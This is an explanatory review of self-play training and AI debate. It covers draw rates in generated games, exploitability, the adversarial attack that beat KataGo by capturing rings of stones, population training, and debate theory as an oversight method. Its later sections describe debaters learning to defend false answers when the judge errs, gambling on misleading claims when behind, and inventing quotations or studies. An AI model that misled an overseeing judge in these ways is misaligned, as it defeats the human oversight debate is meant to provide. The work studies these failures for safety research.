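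Before admitting a game, the program checked that it did not always end in a draw. It excluded games that produced only draws in 80 rounds of random play, and games in which the first player won less than 10% or more than 90% of the decided rounds. Two simple programs, each trying to maximise its own score, then played 40 matches of each remaining game, and at least a quarter of those matches had to end with a winner.

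The simple programs were necessary because random play can hide flaws in a game. In one trading game, random players traded and produced winners. But every available trade reduced at least one side's score, so two sensible players would never agree to one, and every game between them ended in a draw. A model trained on this game could have reached perfect play almost immediately by learning to refuse every offer.

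A separate language model also wrote its own version of each new game from the description, and the two versions had to give the same results. When Li and colleagues deliberately swapped the winner and loser in the code, this comparison was the only test that caught the error.

The collection produced far fewer draws in training than the three original games. The next table shows the average draw rates over the first 20 and the last 20 of 200 training steps. "Running averages" are the *SPIRAL* baselines, and the "combined baseline" is GameSmith's.

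| Model | Three games, running averages | Large collection, running averages | Large collection, combined baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 5.7% → 10.9% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.2% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.4% → 10.8% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% → 30.7% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a broad collection of games prevents drift towards draws. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since draws still became more common in seven of the eight runs on the collection, and the runs were short. The lower draw rates could also arise because the admission tests favour games that produce winners, or because a model that meets each variant only a few times has little chance to learn to play it perfectly.

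The combined baseline makes up for this lack of repetition. It gives equal weight to the results of the variant's four other plays in the current step and to the prediction learned from earlier batches across the whole collection. On a model with frozen weights, Li and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.240 for the other four results alone, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.096 for the combination.

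The program also subtracts half of the estimated value of the position before each move. In the grid games, this value is the exact result if the game is decided within the next two moves, and otherwise the average result of 16 random continuations. If a game is drawn and the rest of the baseline is zero, a move from a position worth +0.6 gets an advantage of −0.3, and a move from a position worth −0.6 gets +0.3. A draw therefore counts against moves made from good positions and in favor of moves made from bad ones. This helps to distinguish the moves within a drawn game. It doesn't help where every move leads to the same result, which may have happened in the 4% to 13% of groups whose results were identical.

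Fewer draws did not reliably mean more learning. When both sets of games used running averages, three of the four models improved more on reasoning benchmarks with the three original games than with the large collection, even though the original games produced at least twice as many draws by the end of training. The smallest model gained 1.9 points from the original games and 0.2 from the collection. With the combined baseline, it gained 2.4 points from the collection, so the choice of baseline mattered more for this model than the difference in draw rates. The comparison between the two sets of games is less reliable, because the models started from different checkpoints and those trained on the collection already had higher scores.

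Using new games also changes the goal from approaching perfect play in one game to playing unfamiliar games well. Li and colleagues tested this on 54 variants the models had not seen in training, in best-of-three series against a fixed outside model. Self-play on the large collection raised the smallest model's share of series won from 39.7% to 42.5%. Self-play on the three original games raised it from 26.7% to 33.5%, a larger improvement from a lower start, even though a quarter of those training games were ending in draws.

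## Does a draw between copies show that neither can be beaten?

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock draw every game, but either would lose every game to an opponent who always chose paper. The draws show only how the strategy does against itself. Even in games where nothing is hidden, such as tic-tac-toe, a program can draw every game against its copy and still be beatable, if it blunders only after moves that the copy never makes.

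### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a strategy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂, one for each seat:

expl = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)].

Here J is player 1's expected reward. The maximum is over every strategy π₁′ that could replace player 1's, and the minimum is over every π₂′ that could replace player 2's. The result is the average reward of an ideal opponent who plays each side half the time. It is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

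If both players always choose rock, paper is the best replacement in either seat. A new player 1 would earn +1, and a new player 2 would push player 1's reward down to −1, so the exploitability is ½[1 − (−1)] = 1, the highest possible value with these rewards. If both players choose evenly among the three moves, every replacement averages zero and so does the exploitability. (Nie and colleagues add the two seats' gains instead of averaging them, which gives 2 for "always rock" before rescaling.)

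| Strategy | Draws against its own copy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 100% | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Each move one third of the time | 33.3% | 0 |

The strategy that draws most often against its own copy is the easiest to beat. Games against a perfect opponent would not expose this weakness either, for the same reason they would not expose the weakness of "always heads" in matching pennies.

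Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in under two minutes for five games, the largest with about 29 billion states. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for such a calculation, but researchers can train an opponent to attack a Go program and measure how often the opponent wins. A failed attack is weak evidence that the program can't be beaten, but a successful one gives a lower limit on exploitability, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well.

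### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single Nvidia V100 processor. Go games normally have a winner, so two copies of KataGo playing each other would each win about half their games instead of drawing repeatedly.

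The attacker also learned in the style of AlphaZero, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the latest KataGo, so it first played early versions without search, then stronger ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

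The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

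A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attack worked even when KataGo searched deeply. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

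Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It won by exploiting a specific weakness. One member of the team, an expert player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer.

Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a copy that stumbles on one starts winning with it. The weakness involving rings of stones was harder to find this way. If both copies think a ring is safe, neither has much reason to spend moves trying to capture it, so their games rarely correct the mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out another, and do not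 claim to have proved it.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

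Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The second used a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

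All three programs lost many games to attackers trained against them, even at 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All of these attackers captured rings, which varied in size and shape in ways that would make little difference to a human defender. Even the original attacker, which had never played against the vision transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The convolutional network therefore cannot be the sole cause, though self-play training or deep learning in general could still be.

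The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the final attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of its games even when the defender used sixteen times that much search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing and that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a sound defence. However, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

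### Strategies that beat one another in turn

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Like rock, paper and scissors, these three form a cycle, so no ranking from strongest to weakest can predict every result.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) separates this kind of relationship from ordinary differences in skill. In a transitive game, every player v has a rating f(v), and v's expected result against w is f(v) − f(w). Improving against one opponent then means improving against all. In a cyclic game, every player's results average zero across all opponents, so any gain against some comes with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

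Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc, and the result for v = (v₁, v₂) against w = (w₁, w₂) is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. With a disc of radius 1, suppose that training starts at (1, 0) and always moves to the best reply to the latest player:

(1, 0) → (0, −1) → (−1, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 0).

Each new player beats the one before it by the largest possible margin. But the fourth player loses to the first by the same margin, and the next step produces the first player again. This training never reaches the equilibrium, which is the point at the centre that ties with every player. A high win rate against a recent version therefore shows overall progress only if the game is mostly transitive.

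Whether real games are mostly transitive may depend on how well the players play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that strategies in games such as Go and StarCraft form the shape of a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. The shape is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards the best ones, where fewer styles of play can trouble an equally skilled opponent.

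They prove that the wide part can be enormous. Suppose each player uses its opening moves to signal a number to the other, and both then play towards a result fixed in advance for that pair of numbers. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. In Go, the players can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows how much cycling is possible, not how much occurs in training.

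KataGo is evidence against relying on the narrow tip for reassurance about self-play between strong programs. In the simplest version of the model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle fits this model only if all its members share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. To test their proposal, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs with different depths and random seeds. They did not train opponents to exploit a particular player, so their samples could easily have missed an attacker like the one that beat KataGo.

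### Training against many opponents

A common way to break such cycles is to keep old opponents and train against all of them. The oldest version is fictitious play, in which each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, replying only to the latest strategy leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every strategy along the way has an exploitability of 1. Replying to the average gives a different result:

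| Strategies so far | Best reply to their average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1/2 |
| Rock, paper, paper | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, paper, scissors | Scissors | 1/4 |
| Rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors | Scissors | 1/5 |

The average approaches the equal mix even though each new strategy plays only one move. To play the average, a player has to pick one of the stored strategies at random before each game, because the latest one alone is still easy to beat.

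The double oracle method replaces the plain average with the equilibrium mix of the stored strategies, which gives redundant or weak ones less weight. Balduzzi and colleagues add a variation that trains each useful strategy only against those it beats or ties. Training rock against paper, which beats it, would push it towards scissors, and doing the same for all three would make them more alike. Training each against the one it beats keeps them distinct. The variation did best in both resource-allocation games tested, including one where players divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. Ordinary self-play did worst when judged by its final player, but when the comparison included every player it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the population methods in the coin game.

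Training can also include opponents that specialise in finding weaknesses. AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II, trained in a league with such agents, called "exploiters". Czarnecki and colleagues see this as a way to cover the different styles of play at the current level of skill. They prove that, in their layered model, training against a population leads to steady improvement if each new strategy beats every current member and the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. In their experiments, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategy. But finding that size in advance would require searching the whole game, which would amount to solving it.

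A larger population does not help if its members are too similar. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) warns that population methods without diverse strategies can get trapped in local cycles that a strategy from outside the population can exploit. For example, a population that contains only rock and paper will always rank paper first, and its results will not show that scissors beats paper.

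Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested how well training against a population of opponents protects a player from new attackers. They first trained players by self-play for 25 million steps in Laser Tag, a simple game where two agents try to hit each other with light beams. On average, a new attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating these players. Training a player against 20 to 80 opponents generally delayed that point, and larger populations helped more, though the results were noisy. In a second game, using more than two opponents brought no significant further improvement. Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computing as self-play for the same number of steps, and it makes attackers train longer without ruling out a successful attack.

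### When self-play provably approaches equilibrium

Despite these failures, several methods provably reduce exploitability towards zero in two-player zero-sum games as the number of rounds grows. This holds for fictitious play's average strategy and double oracle's equilibrium mix. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker-like games, usually reduces exploitability faster. At each decision, it records how much better each alternative would have done and shifts probability towards those that would have done better. Its guarantee, like fictitious play's, applies to the average strategy over all of training.

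A newer approach makes the current strategy itself settle down. Magnetic mirror descent raises expected reward while penalising large changes and drift from a reference strategy, often one that chooses uniformly at random. In matching pennies, the pull towards even choices counteracts the circling that ordinary policy gradients produce. In other games, the pull can also make the strategy settle slightly away from the true equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof of best-iterate convergence for a policy gradient in two-player games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the strategies produced during training, not necessarily the last, comes close to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

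Large neural networks can satisfy the condition that the game has two players and is zero-sum. The other conditions are harder to meet:

- Fictitious play and double oracle need a best reply in every round. Reinforcement learning may get stuck at a poor one, and the network may be unable to represent the best one at all.
- The proofs allow as many rounds as necessary. With neural networks, each round is a full training run, and the number needed can be very large.
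- Counterfactual regret minimisation updates each decision separately, as if in a table. A network shares its weights across decisions, and the sampled estimates of regret can be too noisy for it to learn from.
- Where a guarantee covers only an average or mixture, developers must store the old networks or train another to imitate their average.

KataGo shows that these conditions matter even in games like Go and chess, where nothing is hidden and idealised self-play provably converges. KataGo lacked a training opponent that could find the best reply to the way it handled rings of stones.

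A proof for the idealised method also doesn't make its neural version the better choice. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on their five hidden-information games in 7,000 training runs. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard algorithm that researchers had often dismissed as unsuitable for such games. Neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation did not outperform these three and usually had higher exploitability. PPO needed careful tuning, with a stronger push towards random choices than is usual in single-player tasks. The comparison included only one algorithm from each older family, and preliminary runs suggested that exploitability was still falling for all seven when training stopped at ten million steps.

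## What does debate theory predict when both sides play well?

An unbeatable debate strategy is the best way to win over the judge, but whether it produces true answers depends on the judge and the rules of the debate.

### A two-by-two answer game

Suppose that a question has one true answer and one tempting false answer, and that each debater picks one of them. If they pick the same answer, both get 0. If they differ, the judge sides with the truth with probability q, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The truthful debater then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. These are Alice's expected rewards:

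| | Bob picks true | Bob picks false |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks true | 0 | 2q − 1 |
| Alice picks false | 1 − 2q | 0 |

Under the 2018 rules, the judge must name a winner even when the answers match, so the zeros represent the average result between two equally skilled debaters.

At q = 0.6, a debater earns 0.2 more by giving the true answer than the false one, whatever the opponent does, so both debaters settle on the truth. At q = 0.4, the false answer has the same advantage, and both settle on it. In both cases, the debaters then agree in every debate and receive zero reward.

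The rewards also look the same during training. If both debaters pick the truth with probability p, their answers differ in 2p(1 − p) of the debates, and each debater wins half of those. Starting from p = 0.5, training moves p up when q = 0.6 and down at the same speed when q = 0.4. In both runs, the share of debates where they disagree falls from 50% to 18%, as p reaches 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Nobody could tell the two runs apart from the rewards alone, but they could by checking a few answers against the ground truth.

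If Alice picks the truth with probability p and Bob with probability r, Alice's expected payoff is (2q − 1)(p − r). This makes the game transitive in the sense of Balduzzi and colleagues, with none of the cycles of rock-paper-scissors. Training therefore moves directly toward the equilibrium, which is the wrong answer when q is below one half.

A judge who is right more than half the time overall can still cause this on some questions. Say the judge sides with the truth 65% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. Debaters who can tell the two kinds of question apart will learn to answer the first kind truthfully and the second kind falsely, and they will draw every debate.

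### An even split under assigned sides

When one debater must defend the true answer and the other the false one, they can never agree, so every debate produces a verdict. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the winning answer is correct as often as the true side wins. When each side wins half the time, the verdict is no more accurate than a coin flip, and the judge has learned nothing about which answer is right.

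An even score between two debaters shows only that they are equally skilled, and doesn't measure q, the probability that the side defending the truth wins. If Alice and Bob are copies who take turns defending the truth, each wins half of the debates at any value of q. With q = 0.9, Alice wins 90% of her debates when she defends the truth and 10% when she doesn't.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the honest player's win rate should be compared with the judge's accuracy without a debate, rather than with one half. In one version of Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, the liar did not have to choose a digit in advance and won if the judge named any wrong digit. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the honest player won 51.0% of the games. This is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the judge already got 48.2% right from four random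 pixels, so debate added less than three percentage points. When the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, the honest player won 83.8%, partly because the judge then had only two digits to compare.

### The complexity argument

It isn't obvious why q should be above one half when the debaters know far more than the judge. Irving and colleagues argue by analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle then depends on how much the debaters may say:

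1. With no debaters, the judge can settle only the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer alone. This class is P.
2. One debater can supply evidence x for the judge to check, as with a completed sudoku. The judge can now settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof.
3. If Alice states x and Bob replies with y, the answer is "yes" when Alice has some x that the judge accepts after every possible y. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(question, x, y).
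4. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. One of the paper's examples is counting primes, which a small case can illustrate. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

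1. Alice has to split her total between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15. The true counts are 4 and 2, so she must lie about at least one half. She says 4 and 3.
2. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 15. Alice says that it has one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says one in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15.
4. Bob challenges 14 to 15. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is.
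5. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice had said six, all her smaller counts could have been true too, and no challenge would have worked. Each round halves the range, so a claim about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only 1,000 rounds to settle. The judge adds some numbers along the way and tests whether a single number is prime at the end.

With optimal play and a suitable judge, the correct side wins every time, so q = 1. If debaters can choose their answers freely, both would therefore give the correct one. If sides are assigned, an even split of wins between the correct and incorrect sides would mean that at least one of the theorem's assumptions had failed.

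The theorem rests on two strong assumptions: that the judge follows a procedure chosen to suit the problem, which a human may not do reliably, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To know which half of Alice's claim is false, Bob has to count primes himself, and for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. They describe these results as analogies only and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

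The halving trick also fails when the debated process is random. If Alice describes a simulation with some noise at each step, she can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Bob then has no single false step to point to.

When a question is too hard to settle in the time allowed, a debater can honestly refuse to pick a side. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-move debate about who wins a long board game. Alice claims that the game will last too long to decide, and proves it by holding out for 100 moves while Bob tries to win quickly. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward such an admission only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise both debaters could plead ignorance on every question. Frequent pleas of ignorance would be easy to notice, but it would be harder to notice when a debater should admit ignorance and doesn't,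 and the opponent cannot win by pointing this out.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power, and requires the honest side to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with no such limit. The method is "doubly efficient" because the debaters do a manageable amount of work and the judge does very little. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict the answers from what they learned in training, while the judge asks people.

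Debater A argues for "yes" and debater B for "no". The debate rules work for a class of questions if there are two numbers, c above one half and s below it, such that:

- when the true answer is "yes", A has an honest strategy that makes the judge accept with probability at least c, whatever B does;
- when the true answer is "no", B has an honest strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever A does.

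In the simplest version, A writes out all of its reasoning, B points to one step, and the human judge checks only that step, however long the reasoning is. If A's reasoning is sound, every step passes. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the work.

These rules define a separate game for each question. A's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and B's is the probability that the judge rejects, so the two add up to one. If the true answer is "yes", A can guarantee itself at least c, which leaves B with at most 1 − c, less than one half. If the true answer is "no", B can guarantee itself at least 1 − s, which leaves A with at most s, also less than one half. The side with the correct answer can therefore always secure the higher expected payoff. But that side changes from question to question, so A and B could each win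 half of their debates overall even though the side with the correct answer had the advantage in every debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which human judgement is random, with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, because people do not all give the same answers. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the correct side can guarantee an average score of at least 0.2, the same advantage as at q = 0.6 in the answer game. If the truth wins each debate with probability 0.6, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time, but at q = 0.4 it would be wrong about 98% of the time.

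Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, human raters look at only that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. When the procedure needs a random outcome, each debater contributes a random number and the sum determines the outcome, so neither can choose it. This prevents the trick with plausible noise that defeated the 2018 method.

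The random version needs the whole procedure to be stable, meaning that a small change in the chance of each human answer changes the chance of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements grows with K², and longer work increases it only by increasing K. With K = 1 and the constants in the written proof, "close enough" means within 1/600, and checking a single disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

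The theorem also defines the correct answer as whatever people would conclude if they checked all of the reasoning, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people make consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some of the questions put to it. They also require reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. Otherwise, a liar may be able to construct an argument whose flaw an honest opponent can't find in any reasonable time.

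### Opposed advocates in economics

Before AI debate was proposed, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, parties can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what each party wants can learn a lot from silence, because a seller with a good test result, for example, would have shown it. Competition may then be unnecessary. It matters more when the decision-maker believes only what the parties show, but even then it is not generally enough to bring out all the facts.

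Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state in *Competition in Persuasion* that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known. Opposed debaters often meet this condition. For example, if the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, Bob wants to hide that fact and Alice wants to prove it. But Alice can prove it only if she knows it, and she may not if she is a copy of Bob.

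Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition hides the facts. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its own drug would work. The shares of patients who buy from companies 1 and 2 are then:

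| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 discloses | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both stay silent, they tie at 25%, and patients learn nothing. Making the contest zero-sum would not help, because a company that cared only about its lead would still fall 20 points behind by disclosing alone. But if each company could also disclose the facts about its rival's drug, it would gain by doing so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. The equivalent in a debate is letting each side attack the other's answer as well as defend its own.

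Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why a decision-maker might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out and extend the model. The decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. An investigator who makes the effort to look for evidence in favour of one policy finds some with probability e. The decision-maker chooses a policy if there is evidence for that policy alone, and keeps the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither.

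The decision-maker can recognise evidence, but can only write contracts that pay according to the decision. A single investigator who is paid for a change of policy has good reason to stop looking once he has found evidence for A, because finding evidence for B as well would bring back the status quo, as if he had found nothing. Two advocates, each paid when their own policy wins, both have a reason to search.

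The status quo is a draw between the advocates, and it results when both find evidence or when neither does. If e = 0.25, neither finds evidence in 56.25% of cases and both do in 6.25%, so 62.5% of cases end in a draw. If e = 0.75, the draw rate is still 62.5%, but the two percentages are swapped, so both advocates have found evidence in 90% of draws. The decision-maker can tell the two kinds of draw apart by looking at the evidence, but the advocates are paid the same for both.

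Beniers and colleagues let the search run over two periods, which changes how the decision-maker should reward a draw. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will give up if a draw pays no more than a loss. The cheapest contract that keeps both searching pays nothing for a loss, a certain amount for a draw and twice that amount for a win. Subtracting the draw payment from all three leaves equally spaced rewards, like the +1, 0 and −1 of a zero-sum game. A debater trained on those rewards likewise has a reason to keep arguing from a losing position if it can still force a draw.

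All of these economic models rely on evidence that nobody can fake. Parties can hide it in Milgrom and Roberts's model, but not in the version that Beniers and colleagues use. Similarly, players in the digit experiment chose which pixels to reveal but could not change them. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. In the answer game, such a question has q = 0.5 however well the debaters argue. A language model can invent a quotation or a study, and a judge who cannot look it up has only the other debater's claim that it is false. If opponents can make false reports but lose something by doing so, there are equilibria in which two equally informed opponents leave the decision-maker only partly informed.

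### Equilibrium and training

None of these theorems shows that training reaches the equilibrium it describes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debaters to learn by self-play, and they prove that an honest strategy with a good payoff exists and needs only a reasonable amount of computation. A learner still has to find that strategy by following the gradient from its initial weights.

Even in the answer game this can be slow, because a debater who almost never picks the truth gets only a tiny update towards it, as in matching pennies. The theorems also treat each question as a separate game, but a trained model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that improves its play on one question can worsen it on another.

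Training will at best come close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not try to mislead the judge, though they call this "far from a solid argument". When only winning counts, a debater who is behind gains from anything that makes the outcome less predictable, including a misleading claim. Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage such gambles, but the judge would have to provide more information.

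The value of q also depends on how well the debaters argue. The guarantee of 3/5 applies to a debater who plays the honest strategy correctly. Suppose that false answers are easier to defend early in training, so that the true side wins only 40% of contested debates. Both debaters then move towards the false answer. They rarely defend the truth, so neither gets the practice that would have raised its success rate to 60%, and they end up drawing every debate. This is not an equilibrium of the full game, because a well-argued true answer would beat them both. But neither debater makes that argument, just as KataGo's copies had little reason to attack each other's rings of stones.

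## What happens when both debaters choose the same answer?

When debaters choose their own answers, copies of one model will often choose the same one because they have the same weights. If both choose Alaska and the judge still picks a winner, as under Irving and colleagues' rules, the debaters can learn to argue better for Alaska, but the verdict cannot favour Alaska over Bali because neither debater defended Bali. If the rules score matching answers as a draw, the debaters don't learn to argue better either.

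### Does agreement mean that training is finished?

One view is that agreement stalls training, because copies of a network agree from the start, long before their answers are good, and debating a question they agree on gives no feedback about the answer. Making the model's choices more random may not help for long. Most random changes make an answer worse, and the right answer may be too rare to appear. A debater who finds it may not yet be able to defend it. Training would then teach the model to ignore the randomness.

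The opposing view is that a reward of zero is no reason for a learner to stop, because a debater who keeps drawing could still do better with a different answer. But if nearly all answers still match after plenty of exploration, training is probably done.

The second view is right about the incentive, but a policy gradient learns only from answers the model gives. The view also assumes that the judge favours the truth. In the two-by-two answer game, thorough exploration would confirm the false answer whenever q is below one half. Even when the shared answer is right, neither debater has a reason to look for its flaws, so both get less practice at the criticism they would need if one of them later started to lie.

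*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a similar loss of signal in a model trained to revise its answers after reading other attempts at the same problem. As training went on, a growing share of the revised answers had an advantage of zero, and most of the useful debate training happened early. The researchers attribute this to debating the training problems becoming easier. They could track accuracy as the signal faded only because those problems had known answers.

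### Drawing the answers again

The simplest remedy is to throw away matching pairs and draw new answers. A person or another model decides whether two answers are the same. Suppose that a model gives its majority answer 99% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. Two copies then differ with probability

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198,

or about 2%. The program has to draw about 50 pairs for each debate. If the majority answer comes up 90% of the time, six pairs are enough, but at 99.9% it takes about 500. If the model always gives the same answer, resampling never produces a debate.

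Resampling also makes each update larger. Say that the model gives the true answer with probability p, controlled by a single softmax weight as in matching pennies. The average push towards the true answer is then

p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With q = 0.6, the push is 0.05 at p = 0.5 but only 0.002 at p = 0.01. Keeping only the pairs that differ divides the push by 2p(1 − p), which leaves (2q − 1)/2 = 0.1 for any p. A rare true answer therefore gets as strong a push as a common one. At q = 0.4, the push is just as strong but favors the false answer.

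The program can redraw answers to the same question or move on to a new one. Moving on concentrates training on questions where the model is undecided. A question that splits the copies evenly between two answers produces a debate on half of all attempts, about 25 times as often as the question with a 99% majority. The model would therefore rarely debate its confident mistakes. Redrawing until the answers differ avoids this but requires generating many more answers.

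Importance sampling is a more efficient version in which the program draws rare answers more often and scales down their effect to compensate. If it draws each of the two answers half the time, half of the pairs differ. The rare answer gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the common one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a differing pair is weighted by their product, about 0.04. The average update is as small as with ordinary sampling, but the variance is about 25 times lower. The program also needs the probability of the model giving each answer, which is hard to calculate when the model can word one answer in many ways.

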